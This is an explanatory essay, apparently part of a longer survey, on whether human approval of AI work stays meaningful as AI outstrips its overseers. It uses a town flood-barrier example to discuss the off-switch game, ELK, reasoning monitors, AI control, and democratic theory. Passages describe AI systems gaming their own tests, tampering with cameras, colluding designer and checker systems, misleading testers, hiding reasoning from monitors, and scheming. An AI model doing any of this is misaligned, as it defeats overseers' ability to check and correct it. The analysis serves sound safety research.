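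Dewey (1927), in *The public and its problems*, compares the citizen to someone wearing a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He thinks that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. The public must be able to judge how experts' knowledge bears on common concerns, but it does not have to carry out the investigations itself. Dewey expects more people to manage this than critics of democracy suppose, provided that inquiry and publicity replace secrecy and propaganda. He adds that better tools and common knowledge improve people's judgment, so that someone who tinkers with radios can judge things that the physicist Michael Faraday never dreamed of.

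All these comparisons concern results that people live with and can notice. A guest can tell that the soup is too salty but not that the mushrooms in it will make him ill tomorrow. A family may live happily for twenty years in a house full of asbestos. If a house's foundations will wash out in ten years, the people living there notice nothing wrong until then.

The guest also judges the feast after eating it, whereas the board has to vote before construction starts, so the argument supports holding people to account afterwards better than it supports approval in advance. Dewey wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them in light of their results. The town could revise the rules for closing the gates in this way, but it could hardly revise the foundations once they were built.

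### When to trust an adviser

If a harm is hidden, the board has to rely on somebody who can see it. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied this kind of reliance in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), and Lupia sets out their model in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (2004). He calls a voter competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. By this standard, a board member who knows no hydraulics is competent if she votes as she would have after studying it.

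In the model, a voter chooses between two options, and a speaker, who may lie, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She is unsure whether he knows which is better and whether he wants what she wants. Unless something outside the conversation keeps him honest, his advice can inform her choice only if she thinks he might know this and more likely than not shares her interests.

Suppose that the two options are equally likely to be the better one, and that an adviser who doesn't know the answer is right half the time. Let *k* be the probability that he knows and *c* the probability that he shares the voter's interests. An adviser who knows tells the truth if their interests agree and lies if they conflict, so his advice is right with probability

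*kc* + (1 − *k*)/2.

If *k* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, the voter is right 82 per cent of the time. If *c* is 0.5, he is right half the time however much he knows.

These beliefs make the voter listen, but listening helps her only if the beliefs are true. Lupia lists three conditions that institutions can create to make up for doubts about the speaker: a chance that somebody verifies the claim, a penalty for lying, and a need to visibly spend money or effort to speak at all. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because lawyers can cross-examine them and liars risk prosecution for perjury.

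Lupia and McCubbins tested the model on people who earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another participant advised them, and hidden die rolls determined what the adviser knew and whether he gained from correct or incorrect predictions. Lupia reports that in a range of such experiments, people can choose competently without detailed knowledge. In an earlier study of a California election with five competing insurance initiatives and over $80 million in campaign spending, he compared well-informed voters with badly informed ones, some of whom could rely on an endorsement. He concluded that voters can be competent without knowing the details.

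With an AI adviser, *k* may be high, so the main doubt is about *c*. Verification still works well, since the town can pay for an independent load test. Penalties are harder to apply, because somebody has to catch the system making false claims before its developer can retrain it. The effort of speaking is the least useful safeguard. An engineer who spends a month of her own time on an objection shows that she thinks it matters, but a long objection from an AI system shows much less, because the system can write a hundred pages in minutes.

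### Approval as a training target

Approval can also shape an AI system before anyone uses it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind iterated amplification, proposed approval-directed agents. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever action best achieved some outcome, such as keeping a town dry, perhaps by means Hugh would never have accepted.

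Christiano expects this arrangement to fail more gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does mediocre work, but he doesn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's goals with all his ability. Hugh can also approve changes to how Arthur makes decisions, so a mistake in the original design doesn't have to be permanent.

Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully, however. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Hugh can avoid this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. If he would rate a slightly slower detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it isn't, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.999, and Arthur takes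 it.

The drawback is that whichever is weaker, Arthur (the agent) or Hugh (the overseer), limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer along with the agent, as in iterated amplification. For work that Hugh cannot judge alone, approval therefore depends on the same assistance as substantive oversight.

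In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues introduced MONA, or "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", which applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step for what happens much later. Suppose an AI system designs a barrier and then selects the simulated storms for testing it. If the final test score counts towards the reward for both steps, the system may learn to design barriers with a particular weakness and then leave out the storms that would expose it. Under MONA, the reward for each step depends only on the overseer's assessment of it at the time, including where she expects it to lead. A later test score does not affect the reward for the design, so training no longer favours pairing a weak design with tests that hide the weakness.

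The overseer's foresight again limits this approach. Training may still teach the system to exploit her mistakes within a single step, and it does not reward a design whose merits she cannot foresee. A town might accept a somewhat worse design for a flood barrier in return for a lower risk of such exploitation. But approval during training gives the town no say over the particular barrier being proposed.

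### Teaching the person who approves

Schulman proposed that an AI system teach and quiz a person before that person authorises it to act. He had in mind a future in which researchers have largely solved the alignment problem and AI systems do what people intend. Even then, companies run by AI could decide much faster than companies run by people, and competition would push owners to hand more and more decisions to AI. Schulman would have developers build a limit into the systems, which he loosely called a leash. It would apply to actions such as making a large transaction or firing an employee, and the person would have to understand an action's benefits and drawbacks as well as the reasons for it.

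For the barrier, a lesson might explain how foundations hold in soft ground, and the quiz might ask what would happen if the firm clay lay two metres deeper than expected. A board member who can answer that is much better prepared than one who has read a summary. But if the same system writes the lesson and the quiz, a perfect score shows only that the member has learned what the system taught. If the lesson leaves out the weak ground under pier four, all seven members may pass the quiz and approve a defective barrier. An independent engineer could set better questions, but she would still lack agenda control, the power to decide which designs reach the board.

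Schulman called the proposal "deeply flawed in its own ways". It would slow AI systems down, so there would be a lot of pressure to abandon it. Suppose a company's systems make 300 consequential decisions a day, and each requires a 40-minute lesson. The lessons would take 200 hours a day, or the full working day of 25 people. A competitor that skipped them would save 25 salaries and act on each decision 40 minutes sooner.

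He considered the effect on regulation more serious. Once regulators became involved, they would face pressure to bar AI systems from work the systems should be allowed to do. He gave the example of New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. Similar rules in other occupations could remove many of the benefits of AI. But Schulman thought developers could start on the idea immediately. An assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password is already useful, because it helps protect its user from phishing.

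The leash depends on the system's asking when it should, since the system enforces the restriction on itself.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a 2017 model called the off-switch game to study why an AI system might let a person stop it. The system can act, switch itself off, or leave the decision to a person who can switch it off. In the simplest version, its objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain whether its action would do so.

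Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

on average. A perfect reviewer lets the good action through and vetoes the bad one, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system does best by asking, even though nobody forces it to, because she knows something it doesn't.

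Now suppose that she errs at rate *e* in both directions, so that she blocks a good action or lets a bad one through with probability *e*. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

The value of asking her reaches zero at *e* = 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If she errs more often than that, doing nothing is better than asking her. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth −1.

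The same calculation gives a stricter condition for trusting an adviser. If the reviewer simply follows an adviser who knows the answer, she errs whenever his interests conflict with hers. Asking her is then better than doing nothing only if the probability that their interests agree is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

Real reviewers rarely err equally in both directions, and their error rates change as they tire. Asking a reviewer who approves every action is worth −2, the same as not asking. Asking one who accepts 95 per cent of both good and bad actions is worth −1.9. If she still accepts 95 per cent of good actions but only 20 per cent of bad ones, asking her is worth 4.1.

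The 43 per cent limit on the reviewer's error rate falls as the system improves. If the action is good nine times in ten, acting unasked is worth 7 and asking is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the reviewer makes things worse if she errs more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18 per cent. A widening capability gap could therefore weaken the case for approval both because the system's proposals improve and because the reviewer finds them harder to judge.

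Higher stakes make asking worthwhile again, but only if the reviewer is much more accurate. If the one bad action in ten causes a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, acting without asking is worth −191. Asking is worth 9 − 209*e*, which is better than doing nothing only if the reviewer errs less than about 4.3 per cent of the time. The board may be in this position with the barrier, where a bad approval could lead to deaths.

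All of this assumes that the system has the same goals as the person. A system that gained from every barrier it built, even the unsound ones, would have no reason to consult a careful reviewer.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions in which both sides learn. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and a control layer around it chooses whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"). At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the control layer asks and the person oversees, she can let the action through, replace it with another or switch the system off. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so she cannot intervene when the control layer plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends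 on whether the AI defers.

They prove that if a switch from asking to acting at one step leaves the AI no worse off, it leaves the person no worse off either. The result needs two conditions:

- The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a single shared quantity rises or falls by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing only their own behaviour.
- Apart from that shared quantity, the person must not benefit from being asked more often.

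The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the result is then straightforward, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. They present the conditions as specifications for designers to build in, without assuming that the conditions hold naturally.

If the rewards are only approximately shared, the guarantee weakens. Suppose each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the AI benefits from switching to acting, the switch can reduce the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.1, the limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in the paper's first experiment is 50, so small differences in reward can allow a large loss.

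In that experiment, an agent learns an efficient route to a goal on a grid before the researchers add lava to it. The simulated overseer recognises danger but doesn't know the way, and can only replace the agent's move with a random safe one. The two still learn to cooperate. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fall from about 15 per cent to zero, and the agent's rate of asking and the overseer's rate of overseeing each fall from about 50 to 28 per cent. An overseer who could not have done the task can therefore make it safe by rejecting dangerous moves.

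However, this overseer can always recognise lava, and the shared reward depends on a specification of which actions are unsafe in each situation, which the town board cannot supply for foundations. Overman and Bayati also built 144 more realistic scenarios, such as an assistant that might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the AI and the human, and they report fewer safety violations. But in these scenarios, the next step is always safe if the AI asks and the overseer steps in. The scenarios test whether two learners can work out when to consult each other, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

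### Learning how cautious to be

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the same researchers drop the assumption that one overseer can recognise every danger. A strong agent proposes several actions, and weaker overseers score each one, along with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The method penalises an action for every difference between its scores and those of the default. The agent can still take an ambitious action if the overseers find little to object to, but it falls back on the default if their combined concerns are too great.

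The method adjusts the weight of this penalty after seeing whether the chosen action caused harm. With a target of one harmful action in twenty, each harmful action raises the weight 19 times as much as each harmless one lowers it. Under certain conditions, the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if an adversary picks the situations. In a test based on software repairs, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and the rate of violations closely matched the target.

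The overseers do not need to understand everything the agent can do or agree on what it should do, but somebody has to observe the harm. A long-run average also offers little assurance to a town that builds only one barrier. If an AI system designed barriers for many towns, all with foundations that failed after ten years, each barrier would count as harmless until it failed, and the method would keep lowering the penalty while more towns built them.

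## The case that approval becomes empty as the gap widens

People who approve an AI system's work rely on somebody noticing its faults, either before they approve it or soon enough afterwards. Some researchers think nobody will be able to notice them once the system is far enough ahead of its overseers. The town board would still meet, read the summary and vote, but however carefully its members read, they would accept a good barrier and a well-disguised bad one equally often.

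### Plans that people could not have found

The best-known statement of this view is *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It concerns systems powerful enough to kill everyone if they have the wrong goals. Such a system would be useful because it could make plans that people could not. Those plans would depend on facts that only the system knows, so people could not work out all the consequences from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky infers that if people can foresee every effect of a system's plans, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. On this argument, the board could not fully understand a barrier that is beyond human engineering.

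His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study an honest, correct drawing of one and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physics that nobody knew then. But that person could switch the machine on and feel the cold air. Testing can often replace understanding if a failed test does little harm and the test resembles real use.

Yudkowsky replies that neither condition holds for the most dangerous systems. Developers can only test a system safely while it is too weak to do great harm, and some problems may appear only once it is strong enough. A system that understands its situation can also deliberately mislead the people testing it. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he worries that developers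 have to succeed the first time they build a system capable of great harm.

He returned to this theme in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which opens with the Viking 1 lander. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. No technician could reach it, but its controllers could send it new software. In November 1982, an update meant to help the battery overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and the controllers never regained contact. An overseer who plans to withdraw approval later needs a similar channel for sending commands to the system, and a mistake can destroy that channel.

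### Errors that follow a pattern

Random mistakes in people's ratings can partly cancel out, but Yudkowsky argues that the mistakes are "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If board members consistently underrate the danger of a low sea wall because they like the view, more votes will only help a system predict that error, and a system that designs barriers to win their votes will design a lower wall. How far training exploits such errors depends on how strongly it optimizes for approval.

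An AI critic might warn the board about the wall. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently advanced systems could make a deal with each other. In his example, one system produces designs and has the secret goal of filling the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and has the secret goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. People cannot take part in the deal because they cannot reason reliably about the systems' code. This objection is more speculative than the one about raters, since it requires each system to verify the other's commitments.

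### The diamond in the vault

If the system knows about a fault that its overseers cannot see, perhaps they can get it to tell them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines this possibility through an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system runs the vault's many security devices, and the owner watches through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the current footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they rate highly. The raters cannot follow most of the action sequences, but they can see whether the footage shows a diamond on the pedestal.

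The system may find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage looks just as good, so these actions get the same approval. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find a way to fool all of them.

The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage. So developers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

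Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. If people are right about every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only when something has happened that people cannot detect, and those are the cases where the owner needs the reporter.

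More tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose the owner starts out thinking the two reporters are equally likely. Each would certainly pass 10,000 tests on cases that people understand, so after 10,000 passes they are still equally likely. If people mislabel 50 of the cases, approval favours the wrong reporter, because the direct translator loses marks on all 50 while the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

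For the flood barrier, one reporter would report whether the foundations will hold, and the other would report what the board would conclude from the drawings. Both would give the same answers about garden walls, so the board could not use those questions to tell them apart.

### Teaching the overseers more

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. In one proposal, an operator runs the vault, tampers with it in ways an observer would miss, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer considers only 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training.

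But training could produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator on the training cases. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants might therefore teach people about transistors first. To give this proposal its best chance, Christiano and colleagues assume that methods such as debate and amplification work and that the assistants describe their findings as honestly as they can. They still see a problem, because ordinary training may need less computing power to acquire knowledge than any process that produces explanations. For example, a stronger successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing power to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. If so, the vault's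 predictor could contain knowledge that no assistant could teach people with a similar amount of computing power.

Assistance may not make oversight substantive, because even honest assistants may be able to explain only part of what the system knows. A developer could spend more on assistants, but a competitor that didn't would have a cheaper system.

The argument shows only that training could fail, because the breaker in the game wins by describing any plausible case, however unlikely. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the problem unsolved in the worst case and says such situations may or may not come up in practice. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

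Other researchers have looked for ways to favour a truthful reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one approach, which relies on the fact that a human simulator must contain a model of human beliefs. Developers could check whether a second AI model can use the reporter's internal activity to predict what people will say, and penalise the reporter if it can. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes looking inside the original model for a pattern that indicates the truth even when the model's answers are false, then using a classifier called a probe to turn that pattern into something people can read. But if people choose the pattern using only cases they understand, they may again find one that indicates what people believe.

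### Reading the system's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers something else to check. The reasoning is monitorable if a reader can tell from it when the model is doing something it shouldn't. A note such as "the board won't notice pier four" would be useful even to a board that knew nothing about piers.

Yudkowsky doubts that such evidence will last. If developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they encourage better thoughts but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect. They can reduce this problem by using the detector only to test finished models. But if they discard every model that fails and train new ones until one passes, they still select, more slowly, for models that the detector doesn't catch. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that the model's written reasoning was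 harder to monitor.

### Grading answers that nobody can check

Researchers who measure AI progress already face a version of the board's problem. They normally use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, expect this to stop working in what they call the post-comprehension regime. In this regime, at least one of the following is true:

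- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
- People cannot practically verify a proposed reference answer.
- People cannot judge an answer as a whole.
- People cannot tell a difficult question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Progress in mathematics shows how quickly this could happen. Within about five years, AI benchmarks went from primary-school arithmetic to FrontierMath, whose problems can take experts days. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31.3 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest tier. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which developed and runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated.

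Marro and colleagues doubt that better tools will solve the problems with human evaluation. A person with a calculator, a search engine or an AI assistant must still use it correctly, interpret its output and trust that it works. They expect that as solutions grow longer, coordinating these checks will itself become too much for a person.

They also discuss formal verification, in which a computer program checks every step of a proof. Many tasks are hard to express formally, and a proof may meet a specification that is itself wrong. A flawless proof that the barrier's gates withstand a four-metre surge is little use if the specification should have said five. They add that if an AI system writes a proof too long for people to read, people must trust the system they wanted to evaluate. This argument seems too strong, because a small, independent program can check a very long proof regardless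 of who wrote it. People mainly need to trust the checker and understand what the proof establishes, and for a flood barrier, understanding the proof's claim is harder than trusting the checker.

Marro and colleagues propose accepting an answer if no critic can show that it is wrong. Their method works only in fields where a wrong answer usually contains an error that someone can confirm by checking a small part of the answer, such as a false step in a proof.

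One AI model writes a question and its own answer. The other models try to find fault with both, and a single successful objection eliminates the question. Another model then answers the question, and the question's author either accepts the answer or identifies a specific fault. A critic may also object that an answer leaves out too much to be checked, so a model cannot win by being obscure. The two models can debate the objection, and a panel of other models rules on it. People decide only if the panel's members disagree.

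In a test with eight models and 352 mathematics questions, the authors objected to 618 answers. The panels upheld 566 objections and passed 44 cases to human adjudicators. The resulting model ranking agreed well with the models' results on three mathematics competitions, and it hardly changed when much weaker models, including GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators.

This result is encouraging for weak judges, but the judges in this study could still follow the work they were judging. They had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and could use any tools they liked, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot study superhuman evaluation directly. An unrefuted answer can also be wrong. Of 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question, 160 contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was false. The best models almost never contradicted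 one another, which Marro and colleagues take as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. It could also mean that the best models make the same mistakes.

The method therefore answers part of the pessimists' case. A board may be able to reject a barrier it doesn't understand if somebody shows it a specific fault. If the critics find no fault, that is only weak evidence that the barrier is sound when the designer is much more capable than they are. Marro and colleagues accept that people may eventually be unable to check even small claims, and that evaluation would then need a fundamentally different approach.

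### Refusing to build

People who expect approval to become empty disagree about what to do. One response is to avoid building systems that people cannot oversee. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a few careful developers abstaining would not be enough, because others would build the same thing a few years later. He thought that even if all the leading developers abstained, they would only delay the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. In April 2026, he proposed law as the remedy in an essay titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

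A town that refuses the AI's design might get a worse barrier from human engineers. That is acceptable if the alternative is a design nobody can judge, but the town will still face rising water while the engineers work.

### Deferring to AI systems

The opposite response is to stop relying on checks and make the systems themselves trustworthy. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out what this would involve. It uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People would still settle long-run questions of value, such as how the Earth should be governed, and the systems would remain open to correction by some human-run group or institution.

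Deference differs from what Redwood Research calls control, meaning precautions that work even if AI systems try to defeat them. Redwood expects control to become infeasible once systems are capable enough, and expects anyone who refuses to defer to fall behind competitors. People could begin with partial deference, for example by trusting AI systems with technical research while making strategic decisions themselves.

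Before full deference, several things would have to be true of the systems:

- They are not scheming, which here means secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They faithfully pursue people's interests on long, open-ended tasks whose results people cannot check.
- They have good judgement in areas where they get little or no feedback on whether they were right.
- They can align the next generation of systems while also dealing in time with threats such as rival AI projects and biological weapons.

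The systems do not have to be perfect at the start. Redwood hopes that a good enough system would make its successor better aligned and wiser than itself, and calls the range of such starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". As a simple illustration, if the first system's faults score 10, the score after five generations is about 0.3 if each generation halves the faults, and about 76 if each increases them by half. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach.

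If the first systems are good enough, Redwood tentatively estimates that they would have a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, with perhaps a month's lead over outside threats. This estimate excludes the chance that people choose the wrong systems to begin with. Redwood says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Systems roughly as capable as top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast.

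However, Redwood mostly assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming and anything else that could make tests of behaviour seriously misleading. This is a large assumption because, as the vault example shows, an untrustworthy system could pass every test that people can mark. People would need other evidence that the system was trustworthy before they handed over the work, and if they had it, their inability to check each barrier would matter much less.

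### One generation at a time

More optimistic researchers accept much of this argument but deny that people have to oversee a superintelligence themselves. Jan Leike, who helped develop recursive reward modelling, now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes an earlier statement by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Leike still sees a "much easier" goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on the next one.

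On this view, the vault is a worst case that developers may never face, because they never have to jump from human-level systems to incomprehensible ones. Leike argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Christiano helped devise the vault, but he has also argued, against Yudkowsky, that checking research is usually much easier than doing it. The researcher John Wentworth disputes that claim.

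In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that AI systems first do a great deal of research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. People would then use the results to help automate conceptual research, which they cannot check in these ways. Carlsmith thinks this plan has a real chance of working but could also plausibly fail.

The plan gives the overseers less to do but makes it more important that they do it well. If the town's board appoints a trustworthy engineer who appoints her own successor, and so on for ten generations, the board has judged only the first engineer. It must judge her integrity as well as her work, because after that it depends on her and her successors to notice when something goes wrong.

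*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a similar plan, in which developers build AI agents, confirm that they are not scheming, and then have them carry out alignment experiments. Before each new generation, somebody has to estimate the risk that it is scheming, which involves several tasks that are hard to check. If the agents make these estimates, the developers need a way to tell whether the estimates are good.

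Experience so far doesn't settle the matter. Leike says models have become more aligned with each generation, as one would expect if step-by-step improvement worked. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that developers have so far dealt with the easy version of the problem, in which people could readily verify that misaligned models were misaligned. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety via debate, also thinks the companies' plans might work. In Reed (2026), a summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, he says that compelling evidence for the step beyond human-level systems is still missing, and that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

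## The case for human authority over goals, rules and institutions

According to the fourth position, people should govern goals, standards and mandates instead of reviewing each piece of an AI system's work, so the board may be trying to do the wrong job. Residents are well placed to decide how often they will put up with flooding or whose streets should get priority, because these decisions depend more on what they value and how they live than on hydraulics.

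Much of the case comes from political theory. A modern state makes far more decisions than any citizen could follow, and democratic theorists have long tried to explain how citizens can control it anyway.

### Authors and editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two roles that people can play in making their laws. As authors, they decide together which policies to pursue, mainly by electing representatives who compete to propose them. As editors, individuals and groups challenge particular decisions before an impartial body that can amend or reject them. Elections reduce the risk that a government overlooks a good policy, while these challenges reduce the risk that it adopts a policy that serves only a faction. For Pettit, a policy is good if "public reasons" support it, meaning considerations that everyone in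 the society accepts as relevant.

The townspeople act as authors when they decide that no home should flood more than once in fifty years. A fisherman acts as an editor when he shows a tribunal that the proposed barrier would shut the harbour during the herring season, and the tribunal sends the design back.

Pettit compares this editorial power to that of a newspaper editor, who has three kinds of control. She can reject or change an article. Writers also anticipate her objections and censor themselves. Even when she leaves an article alone, she shares responsibility for it because she could have stepped in. She can save herself work by issuing guidelines in advance, and Pettit regards many constitutional limits on government as such guidelines. If the town rules that no design may close the harbour, the fisherman doesn't have to go to the tribunal each time.

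An editor who cannot read an article's language loses most of this control, since the writer has little to fear from her. The town is better off than a single editor because only one resident has to spot a fault, as long as the tribunal can confirm it. But Pettit thinks that for people to contest what a government does, the government must also make clear what it is doing and why. An AI system may be unable to explain its design in this way if nobody can follow the real reasons for it.

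A yes-or-no vote can be part of this editorial power. The seventeenth-century theorist James Harrington wanted a small senate to propose laws and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them, and Pettit counts the assembly's vote as editorial. In Pettit's own scheme, though, citizens also have elections, courts, ombudsmen and a free press.

People can make mistakes as authors too, even if each of them thinks clearly. Suppose the seven board members vote on three statements:

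- The barrier must withstand a five-metre surge.
- If it must, the town has to accept a closed harbour for part of the winter.
- The town has to accept a closed harbour for part of the winter.

Two members want the strong barrier and believe it could be designed to keep the harbour open. Two others believe a strong barrier would close the harbour, so they want a weaker one. The remaining three want the strong barrier, believe it would close the harbour, and accept the closure. The board therefore votes five to two for the strong barrier, five to two that this means closing the harbour, and four to three against closing the harbour.

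Pettit and Christian List proved that any voting procedure that treats all members and all issues alike will produce such contradictions for some combinations of views. Seven people can notice the problem and vote again, but Pettit thinks an electorate voting in one referendum after another could not, so he wants people to write their laws mainly through representatives. An AI system that received the board's three decisions would have to ignore one, and by choosing which, it would be setting the town's goals.

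### The sleeping sovereign

Pettit requires citizens to stay alert. In *The Sleeping Sovereign*, Tuck traces a less demanding idea, the separation of sovereignty from government, to the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin and to Rousseau. The sovereign settles a society's fundamental laws, and the government does everything else. In 1764, Rousseau told the people of Geneva that they were merchants and artisans, too busy with their own affairs to govern in constant assembly as ancient citizens had. They could still be sovereign if they voted on fundamental laws and left other matters, including decisions to go to war, to a government that did not have to be democratic. He thought the vote was the important act, and that citizens should ideally receive adequate information and then decide without conferring, because he blamed discussion for the growth of factions.

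Tuck sees a similar structure in most modern states, where the people ratify a constitution, often by plebiscite, and elected assemblies pass ordinary laws. The image of sleep comes from Hobbes, who held that a sleeping king is still sovereign while his ministers carry out the orders he gave beforehand. Once a generation, the town could likewise ratify a charter that sets the acceptable flood risk, protects the harbour and names who may order tests. AI systems would design barriers, gates and drains under that charter, and the number of votes would stay the same however many decisions the systems made.

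A reviewer in the London Review of Books asks how a dormant sovereign's will survives, and whether the arrangement is really an aristocracy. He also complains that the British government called the 2016 referendum on EU membership at a time it chose, to manage divisions in the governing party. The town would have a similar problem if only the officials who ran the AI system could call a vote on the town's charter.

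*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of how far an AI company or government has handed decisions to the public. The power to call a vote is one step on that scale. At level 0, the company or government decides alone. At level 1, a representative group of citizens gives advice. At level 2, the group writes rules that take effect unless the company or government amends or vetoes them through a procedure it set in advance. At level 3, the company or government cannot veto them. At level 4, a fixed condition, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts the process. At level 5, the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

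In one of the main experiments so far, which is near the bottom of this scale, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. It trained a research model on a lightly edited version of these principles and used one of them to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the scale too quickly, since a binding process with badly informed participants commits everyone to a bad decision. For the town, level 4 might mean that the charter goes to a vote whenever the sea rises ten centimetres, whether or not the officials want one.

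### From reviewers to institutions

The legal argument for this position starts from the failures of individual reviewers. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions one by one. He concludes that the evidence contradicts the underlying assumption that people can do this reliably. He adds that the policies make matters worse by making bad systems seem respectable and shifting the blame to the people who operate them.

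In one of Green's cases, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The vendors blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use it. In the town, the seven members who approved the barrier could end up taking the blame for the mayor who picked the AI system and the company that sold it.

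Green wants the burden to fall on institutions, in two stages. An agency must first publish a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Some uses are out of bounds however accurate the system is, and he puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work.
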